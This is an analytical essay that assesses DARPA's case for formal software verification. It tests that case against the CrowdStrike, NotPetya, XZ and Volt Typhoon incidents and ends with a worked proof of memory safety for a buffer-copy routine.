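# DARPA's push for formal methods to prevent cyber disasters

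## What DARPA proposes and what formal methods are

In February 2025 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the research arm of the US Department of Defense, held a demonstration day at its headquarters in Arlington, Virginia. It wanted the department's managers to start using formal methods, which use mathematics and logic to specify software or hardware and to prove properties of it. Engineers usually write code, test it, and patch flaws found later, sometimes by attackers. With formal methods, they try to prove that software is free of certain kinds of flaws before it goes into service. DARPA had funded tools for this for more than a decade, but few military programmes used them.

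Kathleen Fisher, then head of DARPA's Information Innovation Office, said the Defense Department and the wider government had developed "learned helplessness" about software flaws. She said officials assume that nobody can prevent the worst failures, so they wait for an attack and then spend billions of dollars on repairs. *DARPA touts ‘formal methods’ for nipping cyber disasters in the bud* (Albon, 2025) reports her remarks and also cites the NotPetya attack of 2017 and the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024. According to Fisher, managers hold off on using existing formal methods tools because the research is unfinished, but the department cannot wait until researchers have solved the whole problem.

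At a DARPA colloquium in June, covered in Breaking Defense's *DARPA aims to make defense firms ‘much, much harder’ to hack* (2025), she compared defence companies to householders who own locks but choose to leave their doors open. She also conceded that formal methods are "not going to solve all problems", and that a well-resourced attacker could probably still get in, though with more difficulty. DARPA's deputy director, Rob McHenry, was less cautious, telling the same meeting that it was the last day of "the cyber-vulnerability era", according to Military Embedded Systems.

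The agency's written case is closer to McHenry than to Fisher. DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* promises tools that can prove the absence of exploitable vulnerabilities across nearly all of the department's existing and future systems, and adds that such a proof "implies someone cannot hack it". Compare Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, an account of High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems, the DARPA programme that used formal methods to harden a drone and a helicopter. They deal only with attacks that exploit coding errors. They set aside weak passwords, bad configuration, untrustworthy users and faulty hardware, and they doubt that anyone will ever fully verify all software. That narrower claim is the one worth testing, and it comes from people with every reason to make a larger one: Fisher created HACMS, as SXSW London's *Kathleen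 Fisher* notes. (She has since left, and in February 2026 took over ARIA, a British research funder modelled on DARPA.)

DARPA also helps the armed services try the tools on selected platforms through its Capstone programme. In its *Request for Information* from early 2025, the agency said its future research solicitations would, where applicable, require bidders to submit a plan for delivering resilient systems.

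### The argument and the evidence it needs

Fisher did not lay her case out as a formal argument, but it comes to this:

1. Most serious attacks exploit flaws in software.
2. A proof can exclude whole classes of flaw.
3. The tools for producing such proofs are ready.
4. So the department should adopt them now.

Supporting the claim about attacks requires records of how real intrusions began, sorted by cause. Counts of flaws are a poor substitute. Fisher (2025), in the slides for *Towards Resilient Systems in an Increasingly Hostile World*, shown that same February, includes a survey in which 84% of codebases contained at least one vulnerability. The 2017 paper cites an IBM tally of about 8,000 vulnerabilities reported in 2012, more than 42% of which had a publicly available exploit, meaning a working attack. These figures show exposure, but not how much damage came through those flaws and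 how much through other routes, such as stolen passwords. Fisher's slides also describe a backdoor discovered in March 2024 in XZ, a widely used compression tool. A trusted contributor had inserted it deliberately, so a proof that rules out programming mistakes would not obviously have helped.

Testing the claim about proof requires comparing verified and unverified programs of the same kind under equally hard attack. A good comparison exists for compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions. In 2011 John Regehr and his colleagues reported on Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, runs them through several compilers and compares the results. It exposed 325 bugs. Only a handful were in CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness, and all of those were outside the part the proof covered. Random programs are no substitute for intelligent attackers,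 so the claim also needs trials such as those in HACMS, where hired hackers attacked the drone and the helicopter.

Whether formal methods are ready depends on how many hours a proof takes and whether an ordinary engineer can produce it. *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025), a report by a National Academies expert committee, reviewed the best-known successes and found that most of the developers who did the verification had or were earning a doctorate in a related field. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) later reported that language models could take on work that had historically required years of expert effort.

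Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion depends on a fourth, that a dollar spent on proof prevents more harm than a dollar spent on patching, monitoring or backups. Fisher and colleagues call the return on the extra effort the right question to ask, but say the cost of insecure software is very hard to measure. Fisher gave no breakdown of the billions she mentioned in Arlington.

### Specification, proof and testing

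Any proof about a program starts with a specification, a precise statement in a formal language of what the program must or must not do. One popular, modest requirement is memory safety, which means that the program never reads or writes memory it should not. Functional correctness is much more demanding and means that the program does exactly what its specification says for every permitted input.

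The Internet Worm of 1988 illustrates how formal methods differ from testing. According to the National Academies, one flaw the worm exploited was in a small network program that copied an incoming line of text into a 200-byte block of memory without limiting the line's length. In normal use this rarely caused anything worse than a mysterious crash, but a skilled attacker could send a long line and overwrite the neighbouring memory.

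Suppose a programmer repairs this with a check that rejects any line longer than 200 bytes. A tester might try lines of 10, 80 and 200 bytes and see all three work, and would still know nothing about a line of 201. Someone who wants a proof writes down the specification, "never write outside the block", and a tool combines it with the code to produce proof obligations, logical statements that must be true for the program to meet its specification. Let *n* be the length of the line and *i* the position that the program is writing to, counted from zero. The obligation is then:

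for all whole numbers *n* and *i*, if *n* ≤ 200 and 0 ≤ *i* < *n*, then *i* < 200.

The statement follows because *i* < *n* ≤ 200. This reasoning covers every length of input without anyone running the program. If the programmer had typed 201 in the check by mistake, the statement would be false, with *n* = 201 and *i* = 200 as the counterexample.

Testing every possible input quickly becomes impractical. A routine that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years.

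Real programs generate thousands of obligations, far too many for a person to check by eye, so a small program called a proof checker does it. The checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the stated definitions and axioms. An outside auditor can rerun it without having to trust the person or software that found the proof.

The auditor does have to read the specification. The National Academies give the example of a service whose specification is to take a line of input, parse it and execute it. Engineers could prove that the service does exactly this, and it would still run any command a stranger sent. The assumptions matter as much, because if the specification permits only messages of a certain form, the proof covers every message of that form and no others.

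Testing is still useful before a proof. Fisher and colleagues advise using quick tests to remove the obvious bugs first, since nobody can prove a faulty program correct.

### Four families of method

NIST (2017), the US standards institute, uses "formal methods" for any software analysis based on mathematics and logic, from type checking to full proofs of correctness. A contractor could therefore truthfully claim to use formal methods after only type-checking its code, which takes far less work than proving it correct.

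Type systems require the least effort. The programming language assigns each piece of data a type, such as number or text, and the compiler rejects code that mixes types wrongly. Some compilers check more than this. Rust's, for example, also tracks which part of a program may use each piece of memory, which guarantees memory safety outside the sections a programmer has marked as unsafe. Fisher describes Rust as a theorem prover that tricks programmers into proving memory safety. Programmers have to learn the language and satisfy the compiler, but they need no training in logic. The method works on as much code as people can write. It doesn't show that the code does the right thing, so a memory-safe Rust program can still send a password to the wrong person.

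In model checking, engineers describe a design as a set of states and the permitted steps between them, and a tool explores every state the design can reach. If a state breaks a stated rule, the tool prints the steps that led to it. Engineers at Amazon Web Services, the cloud computing company, adopted model checking because testing missed subtle design errors in their distributed systems, where a one-in-a-million event happens every second. The search is automatic, but engineers must write the model and keep it small enough to search, since the number of states grows rapidly when several processes run at the same time. A result about the design applies to the code only if someone shows that the code follows the design.

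Solver-based program verification works on the code itself. Programmers annotate each routine with a contract that states what must be true when it starts and what will be true when it ends. A tool turns the contracts into proof obligations and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that automatically decides whether formulas about numbers, arrays and similar data can be satisfied. The solver searches for values that would make a statement false, and if none exist, the statement always holds. The largest example that the National Academies describe is iFACTS, a British air traffic control system of 250,000 lines written in a restricted language called SPARK. Its automatic prover, of a kind that SMT solvers have since replaced, handled more than 150,000 obligations in about three hours. People still had to write the contracts and set upper limits in advance, such as the maximum number of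 aircraft the system would consider at once. They also have to help when the solver gets stuck, and with today's solvers even renaming a variable can break a proof that used to work.

Interactive proof gives the strongest results but takes the most labour. A specialist builds the proof step by step in a program called a proof assistant, which automates routine steps and checks every step. This method can prove full functional correctness, including properties too complex for a solver to prove alone. CompCert's code and proof together total 42,000 lines and took three person-years. The seL4 microkernel, a minimal operating-system core, took two person-years to design and write and another eleven to prove.

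Fisher and colleagues plot the range of formal methods on a graph of effort against strength of guarantee, in which stronger guarantees take more effort. Their example of a low-effort method is Infer, a Facebook tool that checks each change to the company's mobile apps in under ten minutes but proves only the absence of two common kinds of programming error.

### Why the methods stayed rare, and what changed

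The basic ideas are decades old. Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare published methods for proving properties of programs in 1967 and 1969. Industry barely used them before the end of the 1980s and made only limited use of them in the 1990s. The National Academies repeat the reasons a group of researchers gave in 1997: proofs added to development costs, developers had to understand difficult mathematics, and the tools were inadequate. On one naval helicopter project in the 1990s, the prover could take hours or days on a single routine. Brookings' *Formal methods as a path toward better cybersecurity* quotes the US standards institute as saying that formal methods gained a reputation for taking far too long and requiring a doctorate to use. Experts were also scarce, with a 2006 study putting their number at fewer than 5,000 worldwide.

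DARPA credits the change to faster processors, better proof assistants, special logics for low-level code, more automation, and a decision to write code and proof together. The automation is the easiest part to measure. SMT solvers build on SAT solvers, which look for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Daniel Le Berre and colleagues ran winning SAT solvers from the 2002 to 2011 competitions on the same 2011-era machine. The best solver from 2002 needed about 1,000 seconds for 80 problems, and the best from 2011 needed 40 seconds. That is a 25-fold speedup, smaller than the "two orders of magnitude" that Fisher and colleagues derive from the same results. Because the machine didn't change, the whole speedup came from better algorithms. Faster processors brought further gains.

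Writing code and proof together works because programmers who know that a proof is coming can choose simpler designs, and because they still remember what the code is meant to do. Most of the department's software, however, is already written. Fisher and colleagues advise against verifying existing code, and the National Academies agree that formal methods are hard to apply to it. Yet DARPA calls its tools universally applicable and stresses the department's "massive catalog" of old code. Both positions can be right only if the tools for old code do something other than prove it correct as it stands, such as isolating it or replacing it piece by piece. Amazon Web Services chose replacement for the software that decides who may use its customers' data. Its engineers wrote a verified version, deployed in 2024, that answers requests three times as fast as the old one.

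DARPA itself lists four drawbacks:

- Some formal methods demand a high level of expertise.
- Training ordinary engineers adds time and cost, because the learning curve is steep.
- Developers used to conventional work find the mathematical style hard to adapt to, so trained users are in short supply.
- The tools are less polished than conventional ones and need more investment at the start.

The agency answers the last of these by pointing to long-term savings, but gives no figures. The list omits speed, perhaps with reason. Fisher and her co-authors wrote in 2017 that verified software was generally slower, but by 2025 Fisher was citing Amazon's experience that it is often faster. The list also omits a more serious problem, which the 2017 paper discusses at length. A proof rests on assumptions about the hardware and the surrounding software, and if those are false, its result does not apply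 to the real machine. Money can buy training and better tools, but a buyer will find it much harder to notice a false assumption, because the proof checker will accept the proof either way.

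## Decide whether a proof would stop the threat

A proof excludes only the failures that its specification covers. Before paying for one, a programme manager should find out whether the feared failure is among them. Past incidents are good practice, because investigators have often published how they unfolded. The check has four steps:

1. Trace how the failure happened, from the first thing that went wrong to the damage.
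2. For each step, name the property that failed to hold, such as "the program reads only its own memory" or "only administrators use administrators' rights".
3. Ask whether an engineer could have written that property down beforehand, without knowing what was coming.
4. Ask whether software broke the property, or whether a person, a password or a policy did.

A proof could have blocked a step only if the step depended on software violating a property that could be stated. Whether blocking that step would have stopped the attack depends on the other steps in the trace. If the attacker needed every step, blocking one is enough, but if two steps were alternatives, the defender has to block both.

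The same questions work for an attack that hasn't happened yet, but they start from a threat model, a statement of what the defenders assume an attacker knows, controls and wants.

The two disasters that illustrate DARPA's case in Albon's news report give very different results.

### CrowdStrike's faulty update

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security program that runs partly inside the Windows kernel, the privileged core of the operating system. One bad memory access there can crash the whole computer. On 19 July 2024, an update to Falcon crashed millions of computers. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crashes to two parts of the product using different values for the same number.

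Falcon receives new detection rules as data files, and a component called the Content Interpreter compares each rule with what is happening on the computer. In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a type of rule for attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to talk to each other. The definition of this type listed 21 input fields, but the code that fed the interpreter supplied only 20 values. Nobody noticed for five months, because every rule until then had a wildcard in the 21st field, which matches anything, so the interpreter never needed the missing value. The 12 automated test cases had the same wildcard. Then CrowdStrike sent out a rule with a real criterion in that field. When the interpreter tried to read the 21st value, it read past the end of the list and Windows crashed.

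The property that failed was memory safety. Let *m* be the number of values supplied and *k* the number of a field that a rule inspects. The proof obligation is:

for every rule file, and every field *k* that a rule in it inspects, *k* ≤ *m*.

Software broke this obligation on 19 July, when *k* was 21 and *m* was 20. An engineer could have stated the obligation years earlier, since memory safety requires no knowledge of the new rule type. A verification tool run on the interpreter could not have proved it, because *k* came from a file and nothing in the code limited its value. The engineer would have had to add a check.

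But the proof would have had to cover the right code. CrowdStrike checked rule files before release with a separate program, the Content Validator, which relied on the definition and assumed 21 values. Even if engineers had proved the validator correct against that definition, it would still have passed the file that caused the crashes.

A memory-safe language would also have given less protection than one might expect. Falcon's interpreter was written in C++. Rust would have blocked the bad read, but by default it does so by stopping the program, and a driver that stops inside the kernel can crash the whole machine. Keeping the computers running required either a proof that the bad read could never happen or code that handled it and kept running.

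CrowdStrike's repairs took much less work than a proof would have. Within eight days it had written a run-time check on the length of the list and had a build-time check on the number of fields in production. It also added tests with a real criterion in every field, and it now sends new rules to a small group of computers before the rest. Any of these would probably have prevented the outage or kept it small. With a proof, though, nobody has to think of the 21st field, because the proof fails if the check is missing anywhere.

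No attacker caused this outage. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) reports that the company and an outside reviewer found that an attacker could not exploit the flaw. It also describes the mismatch the other way round, with a sensor that expected 20 fields and an update that provided 21. The outage is therefore good evidence that proof can make software more reliable, but it gives a buyer little evidence about whether proof would help resist hackers.

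### NotPetya's three routes

Albon writes that NotPetya targeted Ukraine's power infrastructure, which needs some correction. The U.S. Department of Justice's 2020 indictment announcement, *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged*, lists the attacks on the Ukrainian power grid separately. Those attacks took place between December 2015 and December 2016 and used other malware, whereas NotPetya struck on 27 June 2017. The UK government's *UK exposes Russian cyber attacks* lists energy as one of NotPetya's three target sectors, alongside finance and government.

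Albon also writes that the malware destroyed 50,000 computers at the shipping company Maersk in seven minutes and nearly wiped out an "active directory system" that tracked its container ships. Active Directory is Microsoft's service for managing user accounts and permissions, and it doesn't track ships. The seven-minute figure comes from Adam Banks, Maersk's technology chief at the time, who says in Computer Weekly's *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk’s tech chief* that the malware took that long to infect 55,000 client computers and 7,000 servers. It destroyed 49,000 laptops.

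Albon puts the cost at around $300 million, but other figures differ. ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack* gives at least $250 million. In 2019, Banks put lost revenue at $350 million. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Lessons From Maersk's Former CISO* (2025), he later put the cost of the attack and recovery at $700 million, excluding lost revenue. Anyone weighing the price of a proof against the damage it might prevent has to choose among these figures, and the losses of many other victims are less well documented.

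NotPetya reached its victims through M.E.Doc, Ukrainian accounting software that companies used to file their taxes. Cisco Talos, a security firm that helped with the investigation, concludes in *The MeDoc Connection* that every installation came through M.E.Doc's update system. The attackers had stolen an administrator's login. Three updates between April and June 2017 contained their backdoor, and on 27 June they reconfigured the update server so that, for a little over three hours, it forwarded requests to a machine they controlled.

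Customers were supposed to run only what M.E.Doc's developers meant to ship. That property is easy to state, but someone with a valid login broke it. A proof that the updater accepted files only from M.E.Doc's own server would have remained true throughout the attack, because the files came from that server.

The malware had two ways to spread inside a victim's network. One was to attack an old Windows file-sharing protocol with exploits called EternalBlue and EternalRomance. EternalBlue worked because Microsoft's code miscalculated the size of some incoming data and wrote past the end of a block of memory, a flaw much like the one behind the Internet Worm of 1988. A proof of memory safety for that code would have blocked EternalBlue, as did Microsoft's patch, which had been available since 14 March.

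The other way was to steal credentials. NotPetya carried a modified version of Mimikatz, a tool that extracts login credentials from a Windows computer, and used those credentials with ordinary administration tools to run itself on other machines. *Petya Ransomware* (2017), from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, calls this the most effective method in most cases. Windows was working as designed, since it is supposed to run commands from someone who presents an administrator's credentials. An engineer could have stated a stronger property, for example that no program on an ordinary computer can obtain an administrator's credentials. But Windows didn't have that property, so Microsoft would have had to redesign Windows before anyone could prove such a property.

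The whole attack has this logical form:

spread = poisoned update and (Windows exploit or stolen credentials)

Maersk is close to a natural experiment because, according to Banks, it had already patched its machines against EternalBlue. But a domain administrator, someone with rights over the whole network, had logged on to the server that ran M.E.Doc the day before the attack. The first credential the malware stole there gave it access to everything else. A proof of the file-sharing code would have protected Maersk no better than the patch did. It might have helped a company a great deal if that company was slow to patch but careful with its administrator accounts.

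Banks thinks a different measure, which needs no mathematical proof, would have worked. At an earlier job in the payments industry, staff had to request administrator rights for a limited time, and nobody held them permanently. He guesses that with this rule at Maersk, the malware would have hit 400 to 500 machines. That is only a guess, but an informed one, because he had to rebuild the network.

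Fisher compares formal methods to locks on doors and windows. She also told Breaking Defense that making a break-in harder gives defenders more time. That is true when intruders have to force the lock, but Maersk had locked the door and the attacker had a key, and its defenders had only seven minutes.

### XZ and Volt Typhoon

The XZ backdoor is harder to judge because the software did violate a property that could be stated, but an insider had arranged for it to do so. According to Fisher's slides, five other users of the code-sharing site GitHub vouched for a contributor using the name Jia Tan, who gained a trusted position in a compression project dating back to 2005. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor.

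A specification for a compression tool can require that its output depend only on its input and that it change nothing else on the computer. The backdoored version violated that specification. But the malicious code was hidden in test files and a build script and became part of the program only when someone built it, so a proof about the source code would have missed it. Catching it would have required a proof that extended to the compiled program, and someone other than Jia Tan to control the specification and rerun the proof checker. Very few open-source projects work that way. DARPA's response to XZ, in the same slides, is to watch the contributors. A project called SocialCyber looks for people who joined recently and are working intensely and in a hurry, and treats long-term, steady contributors as less of a concern.

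Volt Typhoon is a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group that has gained access to American telecommunications and utility networks. On a summary page, DARPA describes it as "actively exploiting these vulnerabilities", meaning the weaknesses of ageing systems. But in a footnote to its longer paper, DARPA repeats a description by Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, of a group that lives off the land. This means it uses tools already on the victim's network, so its activity looks like routine administration. Proving those tools correct would not help, because a correct tool works equally well for an intruder with a valid login. The group has also broken in through flaws in routers and firewalls at the edge of networks. Proof could remove many of those flaws, but it could not expose an intruder who is already inside.

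| Incident and step | Property that failed | Statable in advance? | Did software break it? | Could a proof have blocked the step? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike: reading a 21st value | Memory safety | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it covered the interpreter |
| NotPetya: poisoned update | Customers run only what the developers meant to ship | Yes | No, someone used a stolen login | No |
| NotPetya: EternalBlue | Memory safety | Yes | Yes | Yes, but stolen credentials offered another route |
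| NotPetya: stolen credentials | Only administrators use administrators' rights | Yes | Partly, since Windows exposed the credentials by design | Only after a redesign |
| XZ: backdoor | The program does only what its specification allows | Yes | Yes, after sabotage by an insider | Only if an outsider checked the compiled program |
| Volt Typhoon: entry through routers and firewalls | Varies, often memory safety | Usually | Yes | Often |
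| Volt Typhoon: misuse of built-in tools | Only authorised people run the network | Yes | No | No |

Almost every answer in the third column is yes, partly because the properties are so general. Being able to state a property in advance matters more when a failure is peculiar to one organisation's systems. *We worked at the White House, and we’ve seen these cyber crises*, an opinion article by Ring (2026) and Anjana Rajan, discusses the November 2026 outages at Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, which the companies traced to software bugs. Ring and Rajan, who founded a company that verifies critical systems, argue for formal methods because in each case the systems behaved in ways their operators had not anticipated. That is also a warning, since operators are unlikely to have written a specification that forbids a behaviour they did not anticipate.

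### The 80 to 90% estimate

*Correct by Construction for LSCOA* (Mills, Kapadia and Price, 2025), an article on the US Army's website, reports a DARPA estimate that broad use of formal methods can eliminate 80 to 90% of the military's cyber vulnerabilities. The article gives no source for the figure, though Mills was the Army's adviser to DARPA's director and his co-authors also worked with the agency.

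The figure goes back at least to April 2024, when Stefanie Tompkins, then DARPA's director, spoke at an aviation maintenance conference in Chicago. Aviation Week reported her as saying that up to 80 to 90% of the Pentagon's vulnerabilities could be eliminated if the approach spread through the defence industry. The report doesn't explain how the figure was calculated, and the Army's later article dropped the words "up to". On its own summary page, DARPA promises only to "significantly reduce" vulnerabilities. In June 2025, more than a year after Tompkins gave the figure, DARPA announced a scheme to pay companies to try the tools and, according to Military Embedded Systems, to measure their impact.

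One possible basis is DARPA's claim that roughly 80% of publicly listed vulnerabilities relate to parsing, the step in which a program turns incoming data into a structure it can use. However, DARPA doesn't connect the two figures.

Anthropic's (2026) public dashboard of vulnerabilities that its Claude models have found in open-source software allows a rough check. On 2 November 2026, it gave the type of flaw for 95 entries in the standard public catalogue. About two-thirds were memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside a block of memory or uses memory after releasing it. A proof of memory safety alone would rule those out. Most of the others were logic errors, including ones that let an attacker skip a login, forge a security certificate or slip commands into a database query. To rule these out, engineers would have to specify what the particular service should allow, which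 is much more work. The sample is far from ideal because it contains only flaws that AI models found in open-source projects, but it suggests that proofs could conceivably rule out 80 or 90% of flaws if engineers prove much more than memory safety.

However, the share of flaws that formal methods could prevent may differ from the share of attacks they could stop. Fisher's slides include more useful data from the security company Mandiant on how ransomware attackers first got in. Among all the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2024 and could trace to a starting point, 33% began with an exploit, 16% with stolen credentials and 14% with phishing emails. If formal methods had removed 90% of those exploits and the attackers had changed nothing else, about 30% of the break-ins would not have started. This estimate is probably too low in one respect, because attackers also use software flaws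 after they are inside, but too high in another, because attackers who can't find a flaw will try a password instead.

Attackers also need only one flaw. Suppose a system has 100 exploitable flaws, and an attacker has a 5% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99%. If a proof removes 90 of the flaws, the chance falls to 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. Removing 90% of the flaws therefore reduces the attacker's chance of success by about 60%. If more time and money raise the chance of finding each flaw to 20%, the attacker has an 89% chance of finding at least one of the remaining ten. This supports Fisher's concession that a well-resourced attacker could probably still get in.

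DARPA's best reply would be that Mandiant's clients are mostly ordinary organisations with office networks. A drone in flight has no employees to open phishing emails and far fewer passwords to steal, so coding flaws may make up a larger share of the ways to break into it. Settling this would require similar figures for attacks on weapons.

Mills and colleagues overreach in a different way when they write that formal methods ensure code is free from errors "and, thus, cyber vulnerabilities". Systems with error-free code can still be vulnerable, as the stolen credentials at Maersk show. Later in the article, they say that formal methods are not a complete solution, because adversaries adapt and systems that rely on AI give attackers new openings, such as corrupted data.

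### Proof compared with finding and patching

The case for proof also depends on how good the alternative is, and AI has made it much cheaper to find and patch flaws. DARPA itself helped to bring this about. In its AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition that ended in August 2025, seven finalist teams built systems that searched 54 million lines of real open-source code without human help. The organisers had planted 63 flaws. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of them and patched 43. They took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch, and each task cost about $152. A year earlier, in the semi-final, they had found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%. (DARPA describes the final's 68% patching rate as a share of the flaws identified, but 43 is 68% of all 63 and 80% of the 54.)

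The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and the teams supplied 11 patches for real flaws. The organisers knew that all seven systems had missed nine of the planted flaws. Nobody knows how many real flaws the code contained, so searching cannot show how many remain. If the real flaws were exactly as easy to find as the planted ones, 18 discoveries would imply a total of about 21, with three still hidden, but few security engineers would believe that 54 million lines of code contained so few.

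Events since then give them good reason. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects to their maintainers, and it knew of patches for 629 of those vulnerabilities, or about 12%. Outside security firms had confirmed 1,862 of the reported flaws. The other 3,225 went to maintainers without that check and may include false alarms, though the firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed. A patch also protects only the people who install it, and Anthropic doesn't know how many have.

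The low number of patches does not prove that patching fails. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's May update on its work with companies that maintain critical software, gives three reasons the number was low at that point: many reports were still within the customary 90 days that maintainers have before publication, some projects fix flaws without announcing it, and maintainers were overloaded. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies that fix their own code do much better. Customers of one Anthropic product patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and Mozilla fixed 271 in a single version of its Firefox browser. A defence contractor with its own source code and paid engineers is more like these companies than like a volunteer project.

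The slow part of dealing with flaws used to be finding them, and now it is confirming them, writing the fixes and getting people to install them. Attackers can use the same kind of AI to search, so the time between discovery and installation has become more dangerous. A proof avoids this delay for the kinds of flaw it covers, including flaws no search has found yet, because they are never in the released program. But neither DARPA's competition nor Anthropic's count can show that proof would have been better value for money. Nobody has tried to prove all 680 projects correct, so there is no cost to compare with $152 a task, and nobody knows how many of the 5,087 flaws an attacker would ever have used.

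The argument for proof is stronger for military equipment in one respect. Mills and colleagues point out that vehicles and drones may have to operate for long periods out of contact, when no patch can reach them, and that software with fewer flaws needs fewer updates. Updates also carry risk. CrowdStrike's crash, NotPetya and the XZ backdoor all arrived in updates or new versions from trusted suppliers, and a programme that patches faster has less time to inspect what it installs.

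## Write a specification and prove the code meets it

Once a manager has decided that a proof would address the threat, an engineer has to write the specification and prove that the code meets it. For example, the code might be a routine of a few lines that copies a message out of a network buffer, using the length the sender declared without checking it.

Programmers have made this mistake in important software. Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library that became public in April 2014, let an attacker read up to 64 kilobytes of a server's memory with each request. NIST's *BF Specification of CVE-2014-0160 Heartbleed* traces it to a missing check that 1 + 2 + *payload* + 16 did not exceed the number of bytes received, where *payload* is the length the sender declared and the other numbers allow for the message type, the length field and padding. The MongoDB database had a similar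 flaw in December 2025. According to NIST's *CVE-2025-14847* (2025), mismatched length fields let someone read leftover memory without logging in. Ten days after the flaw entered NIST's database, CISA added it to its list of flaws that attackers have exploited.

### The code and its contract

The message starts with a header that declares its length, L. The receiving computer counts how many bytes have actually arrived after the header, R. The routine copies the message from a block of memory called `in` to a block called `out`, which has room for 256 bytes:

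```
copy(in, R, L, out):
    i = 0
    while i < L:
        out[i] = in[i]
        i = i + 1
    return OK
```

Counting from zero, the bytes that have arrived are at positions 0 to R − 1. The sender chooses L, which can be anything from 0 to 65,535 if the header stores it in two bytes. The code never compares L with R or with 256.

The specification is a contract with two parts. The precondition, P, states what must be true when the routine starts:

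`in` holds R bytes, `out` has room for 256 bytes, and the two blocks do not overlap.

The postcondition, Q, states what will be true when the routine ends. For now Q can be "true", which places no requirement on the result, because the aim is only memory safety.

Logicians write the whole claim as a Hoare triple, {P} copy {Q}. It means that if P is true when the routine starts, and the routine finishes, then Q is true at the end. Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* introduced the idea in 1969 with slightly different punctuation. Proving the triple is useful even when Q is just "true", which always holds, because verification tools also generate a proof obligation for every read and write, and memory safety depends on those.

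P deliberately doesn't limit L, so the routine has to handle every value. An engineer could make the proof easier by adding L ≤ R and L ≤ 256 to the precondition. The routine would then need no checks, but every caller would have to prove that it passes suitable values. That makes sense deep inside a verified program, where an earlier routine has already checked the message and a second check would only slow the program. It is the wrong choice for code that receives messages from outside, because an attacker can ignore the precondition. It is also risky if any unverified code calls the routine.

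### The loop invariant and the proof obligations

The loop may run 65,535 times or not at all, and a tool can't examine each case separately. GNATprove, the proof tool for the SPARK language, does expand simple loops into separate steps, but only if they make fewer than 20 passes, according to AdaCore's *How to Write Loop Invariants*, a guide from the company that develops it. For a longer loop, the engineer supplies a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the first pass and that every pass keeps true. For this loop it is:

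0 ≤ i ≤ L, and `out[k]` = `in[k]` for every k from 0 to i − 1.

In words, i never exceeds L, and the routine has copied the first i bytes. The limits are easy to get wrong. An invariant with i < L would fail after the last pass, when i equals L. The Viper Project's *Loop Invariants*, a tutorial on verifying Go programs, shows the error messages for this mistake and for starting the range at 1 ≤ i, which is false before the loop begins.

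The code, the contract and the invariant together produce five proof obligations:

1. Start: the invariant is true when i = 0.
2. Read: if the invariant is true and i < L, then 0 ≤ i < R, so `in[i]` is a byte that has arrived.
3. Write: if the invariant is true and i < L, then 0 ≤ i < 256, so `out[i]` is inside the output block.
4. Preservation: if the invariant is true and i < L, then the invariant is true again after one pass.
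5. Exit: if the invariant is true and i ≥ L, then the routine has copied the first L bytes.

The start obligation holds because L can't be negative and no bytes have been copied yet. The exit obligation holds because i ≤ L and i ≥ L imply i = L.

Hoare's rule for assignments shows that the loop preserves the invariant. Under this rule, a statement is true of a variable after an assignment if it was true of the assigned value beforehand. So the invariant holds after `i = i + 1` if it holds for i + 1 just before. Its first part becomes 0 ≤ i + 1 ≤ L, which follows from 0 ≤ i < L because i and L are whole numbers. Its second part requires the routine to have copied the first i + 1 bytes. This holds because the routine had already copied the first i bytes and has just copied the byte at position i.

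That last step also requires that the blocks not overlap, since otherwise writing to `out[i]` could change a byte the routine had already copied. Programmers easily forget to state this requirement. In *Specification Examples*, Marché (2008) replies to a user of Frama-C, a verification tool for C, who could not prove preservation for an almost identical routine. The contract required both arrays to be valid but did not forbid overlap, and that omission alone could make the proof fail.

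### The failed proof and the repair

The read and write obligations don't follow. The invariant limits i by L, but nothing connects L with R. To test the read obligation, the SMT solver looks for whole numbers that satisfy everything the obligation assumes and break its conclusion, so 0 ≤ i < L and i ≥ R. It might return:

R = 19, L = 20, i = 19.

*Counterexamples from Proof Failures in SPARK* describes how a tool turns such a solution into values for the program's own variables, so the engineer can trace them through the code. Here 19 bytes have arrived, at positions 0 to 18, but the header declares 20. The first 19 passes are harmless. On the next pass, i is 19, which is less than L, so the routine reads `in[19]`. That byte is outside the message and could be part of somebody's password.

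The write obligation fails too, for example with R = 300, L = 257 and i = 256. In this case the whole message has arrived, but it doesn't fit in the output block. Checking L against R would not help, so the routine needs two checks:

```
copy(in, R, L, out):
    if L > R or L > 256:
        return ERROR
    i = 0
    while i < L:
        out[i] = in[i]
        i = i + 1
    return OK
```

Any run that reaches the loop now has L ≤ R and L ≤ 256, and the loop changes neither L nor R. The read obligation follows from i < L ≤ R, and the write obligation from i < L ≤ 256. The other three hold for the same reasons as before, so the routine is memory-safe for every message.

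Hoare pointed out that his triples cover only programs that finish, so a routine that loops forever would satisfy any postcondition. To rule this out, the engineer names a quantity that falls with every pass through the loop and can't go below zero. L − i works because it starts at L and falls by one each time.

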